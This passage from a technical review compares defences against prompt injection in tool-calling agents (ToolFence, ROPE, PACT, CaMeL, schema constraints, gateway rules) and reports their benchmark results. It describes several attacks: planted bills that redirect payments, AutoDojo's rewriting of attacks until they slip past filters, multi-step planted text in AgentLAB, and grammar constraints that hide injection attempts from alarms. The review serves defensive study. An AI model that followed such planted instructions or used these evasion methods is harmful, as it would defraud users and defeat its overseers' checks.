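A second experiment seems to contradict the ablation. Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorized proposals and switched on four checks in turn:

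| Check added | Proposals it blocked | Proposals still admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 31 | 254 |
| Source of the arguments | 23 | 231 |
| Workflow stage | 113 | 118 |
| Number of uses | 113 | 5 |

Checking the source blocked only 23 of the 285. This doesn't show that it is the least useful check, because the set doesn't reflect how often each kind of violation occurs. Li and colleagues took proposals from an agent running Qwen3-8B and added two kinds of violation themselves: using a permission at the wrong stage and using it again after its uses had run out. The source check can't catch either, because the arguments are genuine.

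Both counts are 113, which suggests that these were the added cases. If so, only 59 of the violations were of other kinds. The tool check blocked 31 of them, and the source check blocked 23 of the remaining 28. These counts fit the ablation much better.

No legitimate proposal failed any of the checks. However, that result excludes 39 proposals that Li and colleagues classed as model errors, and they wrote many of the legitimate proposals to match the attacks. The share of clean banking tasks the agent completed is a better guide to how much the checks hinder legitimate work. It fell from 41.67% with only the tool check to 39.58% with all four.

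### When the attacker controls the named source

All five proposals that got through came from one banking task. According to Li and colleagues, the user's request gives the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". That number satisfies the binding, which requires an account from the request. A fraudster who deceives the user before the agent starts work can therefore defeat any check that relies on the user's words.

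A more common problem is that the user names a source that an attacker can edit. One AgentDojo task is to pay the bill in `bill-december-2023.txt`, and the attack text is in that file. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a critique of agent benchmarks, points out that the attack text replaces the payment details, so the agent can't complete the task even if it ignores the attack.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what a capable attacker can do with this file. Its program uses a language model to rewrite an attack over six rounds, and its only feedback is how often each version succeeds. The original text addressed the agent directly and told it to send money. PIGuard, a filter for suspicious sentences, removed nearly all of it. The rewritten version looked like an ordinary bill for a small fee, with a notice that the payee's account had changed. PIGuard let it through, and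 the agent paid the attacker.

The rewritten bill is close to what Kim and colleagues call data injection, in which false information misleads the agent without any explicit command. Under the rule Li and colleagues describe, a derived binding would also accept the attacker's account, because the account appears in the file the user named. Their 0% result on AgentDojo must therefore be partly due to other checks, or to the agent ignoring the cruder attack text in that benchmark.

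Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, take a stricter approach. ROPE accepts a sensitive value from three kinds of source:

- the user's request, or identity details that the platform keeps for the user
- messages whose sender the platform has verified, if the user named that sender
- the user's own records, such as past payments, in fields that outsiders can't edit

A file or web page with no verified author doesn't qualify, even if the user names it. In one test without any attack, a user asked an agent to pay an electricity bill. The agent read the bill correctly and tried to pay 1,810 to the account listed on it. ROPE blocked the payment because the account number appeared nowhere else.

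A check can't use origin to tell a real account number from a forged one, because both would appear in the same place. Accepting the number from the file exposes the user to fraud, but rejecting it stops the agent from paying genuine bills. The safest option is to compare the number with a second source, such as a saved payee or last month's payment to the same company. For a new company, the agent can ask the user to confirm the account number.

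ROPE can treat the parts of one tool result differently. A customer's order history contains order numbers that the shop generated and descriptions that sellers wrote, and ROPE can treat only the order numbers as trusted. If the customer asks for a refund on "the cheaper of my last two orders", a suitable rule accepts order numbers from the shop's own field. But ORD-10482 and ORD-10511 are both in that field, so a false note could still steer the agent to the wrong one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't establish whether the agent chose correctly among acceptable values.

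### Should one source rule apply to every task?

ROPE has a model choose the source rules from each user's request. To see whether this was worthwhile, Ma and colleagues replaced the model with fixed rules and ran a GPT-4o-mini agent on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks:

| Source rules | Clean tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every sensitive value must come from the request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
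| One default rule per argument, the same for all tasks | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Rules chosen for each request | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Any value the agent has seen is acceptable | 35.0% | 30.6% |

Without a defence, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks. Rules chosen for each request recovered much of the utility that strict fixed rules lost, while almost no attacks succeeded. *AutoDojo*, which shares four of its six authors with *ROPE*, reports that the same attack succeeded against ROPE in 2.1% of cases on this model, so the 0.3% rate depends on more than ROPE's design.

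The model that chooses the rules has to be good. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, which loosened 2 of the default rules. When they substituted Gemini-3-Flash, it loosened 67, and the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. Forbidding the model to loosen any default brought the rate back to zero with every model they tried, but with the cheaper models the agent completed at most 18.3% of tasks. A shop with a small set of common requests could avoid the problem by having a developer write the rules.

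When comparing a value with its source, a simple text search would find `evil.com` inside `notevil.com` and accept the wrong site, so ROPE requires the whole value to match. However, exact matching can reject an event title that the agent has reworded, or a total that it has correctly added up from trusted amounts, so it suits account numbers and order numbers much better than names and sums.

### A recipient needs a stricter rule than a message

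Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page has to influence the email's text but should not influence who receives the email. A rule that makes one decision for the whole call must either block this email or allow one that the page's author has redirected.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a system built on this distinction that gives each argument a role. Recipients, web addresses and file paths are targets, which need a trusted source, while the text of a message is content, which can come from anywhere. Commands, passwords, fields that select objects and fields that change a tool's behaviour have roles of their own.

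PACT also follows values from one tool call to the next. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps both lists of sources and the lower of the two trust levels:

$$\text{sources} = O_1 \cup O_2, \qquad \text{trust} = \min(\tau_1, \tau_2).$$

An attacker's address therefore stays untrusted even after the agent copies it into a calendar entry and reads it back. In a controlled test, PACT stopped 100% of attacks with this tracking and 80% without it. Removing the roles didn't let any attacks through, but it cut utility from 100% to 40%.

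Those tests supplied the correct source of every value. In practice, PACT has to work out each source, partly with a language model. On 20 real tools, it assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources correctly. Fan and colleagues report 100% security on AgentDojo for three models, but without any defence two of those models already resisted 26 of the 27 attacks and the third resisted 24. The defence therefore stopped only one more attack for each of the first two models and three more for the third. The error rate on sources is better evidence of how much work remains than the AgentDojo scores are.

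A check that allows outside text in a message can let an attacker's text through. In one AgentDojo case, the user asked an agent to summarize an article and send the summary to Alice. The article contained an instruction to send her a phishing link. ROPE allowed the message because the user had named Alice, and she received the link.

In ROPE's tests against the standard attack, 51 attacks succeeded across all models and both benchmarks. Of these, 21 placed harmful text in a message to a legitimate recipient, and 23 involved only the agent's reply to the user, which no check on tool calls can detect. The other 7 exploited requests that relied entirely on outside content for a sensitive value.

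### CaMeL: tracking a value through a program

ToolFence and ROPE compare a finished argument with the text of its permitted sources. CaMeL, a 2025 system by a team that included two of AgentDojo's creators, instead records where each value comes from as it is computed. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes how it works:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
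2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract it.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python examines the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

For the bill, the program might look like this in simplified form:

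```python
bill = read_file("bill-december-2023.txt")
payee = extract("the payee's account number", bill)
amount = extract("the amount due", bill)
send_money(payee, amount)
```

An instruction hidden in the bill can't add a line to this program, because the privileged model never reads the bill. It can change only the values of `payee` and `amount`. Both values carry a tag that traces them to the file, and the policy for `send_money` determines whether that source is acceptable. If an attacker controls the bill, CaMeL therefore presents the same choice as ToolFence and ROPE, which is whether to accept values from that source.

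A value can have the right format and still be untrustworthy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of tool-calling agents, gives an example in which a quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email. The address arrives in a structured field but is still labelled untrusted. A schema would accept the address without any indication of where it came from.

Tags work better than text matching when the agent calculates something. If a program adds two trusted amounts, the interpreter can trace the total back to them, even though the total appears in neither source. The drawback is that the agent has to commit to a program before it sees any results.

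That drawback is greatest when tools are poorly documented. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output and then decide how to use it, but CaMeL's privileged model must write code to handle the output before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that the tool descriptions needed full schemas for returned data before the system reached reasonable utility. The original CaMeL tests needed the same addition. Developers have to write these schemas only once per set of tools.

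### What does CaMeL cost?

The ToolFence paper found that no AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks. On 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, an undefended agent took 6.31 seconds on average, ToolFence 10.3 and CaMeL 81.7. CaMeL is slower because it makes extra model calls to write a program, correct its errors and consult the quarantined model.

They are competitors with an interest in showing that ToolFence is faster, and they adapted CaMeL's code to their own test system. Two other groups also measured its effect on AgentDojo tasks without an attack:

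| Tested by | Model | Utility without a defence | Utility with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (ToolFence) | Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| Fan and colleagues (PACT) | Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% |
| Fan and colleagues (PACT) | GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% |
| Ma and colleagues (AutoDojo) | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| Ma and colleagues (AutoDojo) | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Ma and colleagues (AutoDojo) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% |

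In every row, the agent fails between about a third and three-fifths of the tasks it could otherwise complete. None of the three groups is neutral, since each has its own rival system. But Ma and colleagues used the original code and policies in their *AutoDojo* tests, and the three groups' results agree, so the large loss of utility is unlikely to be just the result of one team's poor setup. Only ToolFence's developers measured the 13-fold delay, so it lacks this support.

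Some results that show a larger loss in completed tasks probably overstate it. In ROPE's tests, CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks, but this may be partly because it lacked the necessary policies. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each setting.

Fan and colleagues also say that CaMeL makes one decision for a whole call, and they attribute its lost utility to this. But *CaMeLoT* describes policies that receive each argument with its tags, so a policy could be strict about an email's recipient and lenient about its text. The difference between PACT and CaMeL may therefore come more from the policies people have written for CaMeL than from its design.

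### Attacks spread over many steps

ToolFence's weakest results were on AgentLAB. Attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max, 38.3% with Llama3.3-70B and 20.1% with GPT-4.1-mini. Without a defence, the rates were between 76% and 82%.

AgentLAB has 644 cases in 28 environments, but Li and colleagues mainly used its office workspace. There, an attacker plants related pieces of text in search results, emails, calendar entries and files. Each piece looks harmless and makes the next step seem necessary.

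The ToolFence paper identifies two causes of the remaining failures. An attacker can add a false option to the records, and choosing it may satisfy every rule. Planted text can also make a harmful action look like a necessary part of the user's task, so the reviewing model grants an overly broad permission. This second failure comes from the same feature that preserved ToolFence's utility in the ablation.

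In tests on three models, ROPE stopped every AgentLAB attack. Without a defence, between 28.7% and 71.0% of the attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues say this is because spreading an attack over several steps doesn't change where the attacker's value comes from. ROPE also never adds permissions partway through a task. But ROPE's tests used the banking, Slack and travel settings and ToolFence's tests did not, so the results don't show which system is better against long attacks.

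### Attackers who adapt, and newer models

The AgentDojo result for ToolFence is an average over six standard attack wordings, none written with ToolFence in mind. An automated attacker generated the AgentLAB attacks, but it refined them against a different model, and Li and colleagues replayed them unchanged. Nobody has reported results against an attacker who studied ToolFence's refusals and tried again.

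For other defences, such attackers make a large difference. These are *AutoDojo*'s results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Standard attack | Attack rewritten against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, which filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT, in which a model judges changes of plan | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's rate was at most 1.8% on all five models. Rewording an attack doesn't help against a check that compares a value with its permitted sources, because Mallory's account number comes from the same place however the message is worded. ToolFence's bindings should resist rewording too. Its reviewing model is a more promising target, because an attacker can try to make the agent request permissions that look reasonable.

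The four models in ToolFence's main tests date from December 2024 to September 2025, and newer models may behave differently. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, the standard attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, and rewriting the attack raised the rate to 1.8%. With a model like that, even a perfect defence would prevent few successful attacks on this benchmark. But the standard attack succeeded in 22.6% of cases against DeepSeek-v4-Flash, a 2026 model, so developers can't assume that a recent model will reject a planted account number by itself.

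## Where should the check run, and whose schema should it trust?

To check where an account number came from, a program needs the agent's conversation. To check who owns an order, it needs the shop's database. Few systems have one program with access to both, so it matters where each check runs. Code can check the kettle refund, `refund_order("ORD-10482", 35)`, in four places:

| Place | Information available | What it can enforce | If it is the only check |
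|---|---|---|---|
| The model provider, while the model writes the call | The schema and the text so far | The form of the arguments | Any well-formed refund passes, including one on a stranger's order |
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | The caller's identity and the arguments | Limits that depend on the caller | A stranger's order passes, as does any call that bypasses the gateway |
| The tool's own code | The arguments, the session and anything the code looks up | The whole schema, ownership and prices | One forgotten check leaves a tool open |
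| The backend, which holds the records | The stored orders and past refunds | Ownership and running totals | The agent gets little help in correcting mistakes |

### Constraining the call while the model writes it

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. With constrained generation, software limits which tokens the model can use, so that the finished call fits the schema. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer this for tools that a developer marks with `strict: true`. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* calls the technique grammar-constrained sampling. It generally works like this:

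1. The provider compiles the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules for what counts as valid text.
2. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
3. The software sets the probability to zero for every token that can't lead to a valid call.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, then picks a token.
5. It adds the token to the call and returns to step 2 until the call is complete.

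If $V(x)$ is the set of tokens that the grammar permits after the text $x$, the new probability of a permitted token $t$ is

$$p'(t \mid x) = \frac{p(t \mid x)}{\sum_{v \in V(x)} p(v \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the schema for `update_order` allows only `preview` and `apply`, but a planted note has led the model to favor `force`. If each mode is one token, the model might give `force` a probability of 0.90, `apply` 0.08 and `preview` 0.02. After step 4, `apply` has a probability of 0.8 and `preview` 0.2. The model will probably write `apply`, and nobody gets an error.

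A validator that checked the finished call would have rejected `force`. Constrained generation instead produces a different call that fits the schema. This is harmless if `apply` still follows the shop's rules, but it can produce the wrong amount. Under a ceiling of 200, a model that starts writing 5000 digit by digit has to stop at 50, and the customer could get a refund that nobody requested.

Constraining the model's output with a grammar can also hide attacks. AWS advises developers to set an alarm for a rise in validation failures, since this may indicate attempted injections. If the grammar prevents the model from writing `force`, an attempt to make it do so never reaches the validator and can't set off the alarm.

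### Which keywords do the providers enforce?

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* list the parts of JSON Schema that each company supports:

| Keyword | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| `enum` | Enforced, except for capitalization | Enforced |
| `required` | Enforced | Enforced, and must list every field |
| `additionalProperties: false` | Mandatory | Mandatory |
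| `pattern` | Enforced for simple expressions | Enforced |
| `minimum`, `maximum` | Request rejected | Enforced |
| `maxItems` | Request rejected | Enforced |
| `if` and `then` | Not on the supported list | Not on the supported list |

OpenAI supports patterns, as well as limits on numbers and lists, except in fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own data.

The shop's original refund schema meets OpenAI's requirements, but Anthropic would reject it because of the limits on `amount`. Anthropic's examples limit the number of airline passengers by listing the numbers 1 to 10 in an `enum`. That is impractical for refunds, since a ceiling of 200.00 would need 20,000 entries, so the shop would have to leave the limits out of the strict schema and check them later. Developers can often replace `if` and `then` with `anyOf`, which both companies support.

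Even supported keywords are not always enforced. Anthropic warns that a refusal, or a response that reaches its length limit, may not fit the schema, and OpenAI gives a similar warning. Strict mode may also be off without the developer noticing. If a developer leaves out the `strict` setting, OpenAI's newer Responses interface tries to convert the schema and falls back to best effort if it can't. The older Chat Completions interface is non-strict by default. Setting `strict: true` explicitly makes OpenAI reject an unsuitable schema instead of falling back to best effort.

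Listing each customer's order numbers in the schema is also less attractive in strict mode. Each new list requires a new grammar, which delays the first request that uses it. Anthropic stores compiled schemas separately from messages and with weaker protection for health data, so it tells developers to keep patients' information out of `enum` values.

### Correct form gives no permission

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that a model released in August 2024 followed complex schemas 100% of the time with this feature, while an older model without it did so less than 40% of the time. Some of the improvement came from training. The result shows that calls can follow a schema very reliably, but it doesn't show whether a given call should be made.

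mistral.rs' *Strict tool calling*, the documentation for software that runs open models, describes the limit clearly. Strict mode doesn't decide whether the model calls a tool. It only constrains the arguments if the model does. It also has no effect on a program that sends a call to the tool without going through the model.

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, tested how much protection comes from checking only the form of a tool call. They replayed scripted tool calls and altered some to make them unsafe, for instance by pointing a file tool outside its workspace. Checking types and `enum` values blocked none of the unsafe actions. Adding constraints on arguments and limits on calls and costs blocked 59.7%, but task success fell from 35.6% to 13.3%.

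The test used simulated tools and no language model, and most tasks failed even without any checks, so its success rates are a poor guide to how real agents would perform. The result of zero is easier to accept, because a path to a forbidden file is still a string and passes a check that only requires one.

### A gateway rule for refunds

A gateway receives an agent's tool calls and forwards the ones it allows. In AWS's version, part of its Bedrock AgentCore service, developers write the rules in Cedar, a language for authorization policies. A rule names a caller, a tool and a gateway, and can add conditions on the arguments. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example that lets one user, John, issue refunds within a limit. A rule for the shop could set one ceiling for customers and another for supervisors:

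```cedar
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___refund_order",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  ((principal.getTag("role") == "customer" &&
    context.input.amount <= 200) ||
   (principal.getTag("role") == "supervisor" &&
    context.input.amount <= 1000))
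};
```

The `principal` is the caller, and its tags come from the caller's login. `context.input` holds the tool's arguments. The rule assumes that amounts are whole numbers. If it is the only rule, it has these effects:

| Caller | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer C-311 | `refund_order("ORD-10482", 35)` | Allowed |
| Customer C-311 | `refund_order("ORD-10482", 500)` | Blocked |
| Supervisor | `refund_order("ORD-10482", 500)` | Allowed |
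| Customer C-311 | `refund_order("ORD-10483", 35)` | Allowed |

Unlike a fixed schema, the Cedar rule can distinguish the two refunds of 500, because it can also check the caller's role. But it allows the refund on the stranger's order, because it can't look up who owns ORD-10483. AWS's *Policy schema constraints* lists the tool's arguments as the only context available to a rule, although AWS's *Policy authoring guide* also describes rules that use the current time.

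The gateway can do more if the login contains the relevant fact. For example, if the login's tags include the customer's number, a rule for `search_orders` can require the filter's customer to match that tag, which stops C-311's agent from searching C-402's orders.

All of this depends on whose identity reaches the gateway. AWS also lets callers identify themselves with AWS credentials, but these callers have no tags. If the support agent connected with its own AWS credentials, the gateway would receive the agent's identity instead of the customer's, and the rule above would block every refund.

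Cedar blocks any call that no rule permits, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`, as AWS's *Policy common patterns* explains. If nothing forbids a call, one matching `permit` is enough to allow it. So if a colleague later added a `permit` rule that let supervisors use every tool, their ceiling of 1,000 would no longer apply. A limit that should always hold is therefore safer as a `forbid` rule.

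Rules also need tests at their boundaries. AWS describes John's limit as "$500 or less", but the rule uses `< 500`, so it would block a refund of exactly $500.

### AWS's layers and another gateway

AWS recommends layering strict tool use, a JSON Schema check just before the tool runs, Cedar rules at the gateway, and a separate reasoning service for logical constraints. According to Anthropic's documentation, strict tool use on Amazon Bedrock is available only through an older integration, with Claude Opus 4.6 and some other models of that generation or earlier. A developer who uses newer Claude models there has to start with the JSON Schema check.

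AWS assigns rules that depend on outside facts, such as who owns an order, to that second layer. The tool's ordinary code has to apply them there because a JSON Schema validator can't.

In Caldeira's banking demonstration, calls pass through a different product, agentgateway, whose rules are written in an expression language called CEL. These rules can also test arguments together with the caller's identity, but the demonstration uses them only to allow `transfer_funds` by name. The gateway then forwards the call and leaves the schema check to the tool server.

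Both products can therefore support similar rules, but a gateway that receives every call may not check any arguments. In Caldeira's setup, a call for a large transfer could pass through the gateway without the approval code.

### The tool's own code and the backend

The tool's code can combine the arguments with the customer's session and the order record. It can enforce any schema keywords that the model provider doesn't support, fill in the customer number through server-side binding, and compare the refund with the price. But developers have to remember to add the checks to every tool, and Grackle's developers did not.

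A backend check also covers calls from the website, from scripts and from tools whose developers forgot something. The shop's database could check and record a refund in one statement:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + $3
WHERE id = $1 AND customer = $2
  AND $3 > 0 AND refunded + $3 <= total;
```

Here `$1` is the order number, `$2` is the customer number from the verified login and `$3` is the amount. The shop pays only if the statement updates a row. If C-311's agent names ORD-10483, no row matches. A second refund of 35 on the kettle also fails, because the total refunded would exceed the price. The single statement also keeps two simultaneous refunds from both passing.

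If the backend were the only check, the agent would get a poor explanation of a failure, because an update that matches no row doesn't show which condition failed.

A refund for C-311's coffee machine instead of the kettle could pass a check in all four places, because C-311 owns both orders. A provenance binding could catch the error, but that check has to run in the application that manages the agent's conversation, since the later places normally receive only the finished call. Wherever a check runs, the checker and the executor must act on the same parsed call.

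### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Besides requiring servers to validate inputs, the protocol recommends that clients, the programs that connect agents to servers, show users a tool's inputs before sending them, so that users can spot data that shouldn't leave. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) adds rules for the schemas themselves:

- A schema must be valid in the edition of JSON Schema that it declares, or in the 2020-12 edition if it declares none.
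- Software must not automatically fetch parts of a schema from a network address. If a missing part prevents validation, the software should reject the schema instead of treating it as permissive.
- Software should limit the size of schemas or the time spent on validation, so that a malicious schema can't stall it.

The rule against automatic fetching also helps with reviews. If part of a schema were on somebody else's website, the website's owner could change the limits after the shop had approved them.

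For a tool without arguments, the protocol recommends a schema that accepts only an empty object, since `"type": "object"` alone would admit any fields.

Servers can attach annotations that describe a tool's behavior, such as a label for tools that only read data. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If a client skipped approval for every tool labeled read-only, a malicious server could avoid approval by adding the label. Self-reported client and server names are also unverified, so a gateway shouldn't grant a client extra access because it reports the name `shop-support`.

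### Why the operator needs its own copy of the schema

Suppose the shop connects its agent to a delivery company's server. The server offers a tool, `track_parcel`, whose schema accepts only a parcel number. A check against that schema limits only what the agent sends. The delivery company could still store the number, share it or ignore its own schema.

The company also controls the schema, and the protocol lets a server change its list of tools. The company could later add a field for the customer's phone number. If the shop always used the latest schema, the model might start filling in the new field, and the validator would accept it.

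The shop, as the agent's operator, should therefore keep a copy that somebody has reviewed:

1. A reviewer checks the tool's description, schema and, if possible, code.
2. The shop stores the approved schema, which can be stricter than the server's.
3. The agent's model receives the stored schema, and the client or gateway checks each call against it.
4. If the server's version changes, the shop suspends the tool or keeps to the old schema until somebody reviews the change.

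AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends a similar registry. Each entry records a fixed version of the tool, the sensitivity of its data and the date its review expires. AWS warns against keeping the registry as a document that no software enforces, because agents can then keep using unreviewed tools.

Pinning a version helps most when the shop runs the tool itself. If the delivery company runs it on a remote server, the company can change the code without changing the schema, and comparing schemas won't reveal the change.

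### Effects that the arguments don't reveal

Even an honest schema describes only a tool's inputs. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a tool called `write_file`, which takes a path and some content. Its description covers only the writing of a file. In simplified form, the code does something else first:

```python
def write_file(path, content):
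    metrics.send({"method": "write_file", "bytes": len(content)})
    save(path, content)
```

The first line of the function sends the tool's name and the size of the file to a metrics service. Adam and colleagues added this line to imitate a recent data leak in another agent system. The schema could restrict the path to one folder and limit the length of the content, but neither restriction would reveal or prevent the transmission. `refund_order` could likewise send a copy of each refund to an outside company without any change to its arguments.

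The prototype examines the tool's code as well as the arguments. Without running the tool, it automatically lists the tool's possible effects, such as writing to files or the network. For `write_file`, the list would show that the content can influence what the tool sends over the network. The client compares this list with a policy for the current task and can block the tool when the files are confidential.

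The analysis can't determine which file a future call will write to, because the path arrives only with the call. Developers therefore wrap each file or network operation in a small sandbox, code that checks the operation against the policy just before it runs. The analysis confirms that the developers used the sandboxes and didn't alter the policy before the check.

Adam and colleagues tested this on three programming scenarios, each with one version that the system should allow and one that it should block. In one scenario, an agent published a project that contained either a harmless settings file or one with a secret key. The full system made all six decisions correctly. The analysis alone got five right because it blocked a legitimate file write. A single sandbox around the whole tool server, with one policy for every task, got three right, no better than no protection.

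The developers chose the six test cases themselves, so the results show only that the idea can work. The prototype supports tools written in Rust, and in the tests it was given the correct policy for each task. A complete system would also need proof that a remote server runs the code that was analyzed. Adam and colleagues suggest using security hardware for this.

The analysis also stops where the tool calls an outside system, such as a database or a web service. It could show that `refund_order` contacts a payment company, but not what the company does with the order number. For such a tool, the shop has to limit what data the tool sends and what the tool's account is allowed to do.
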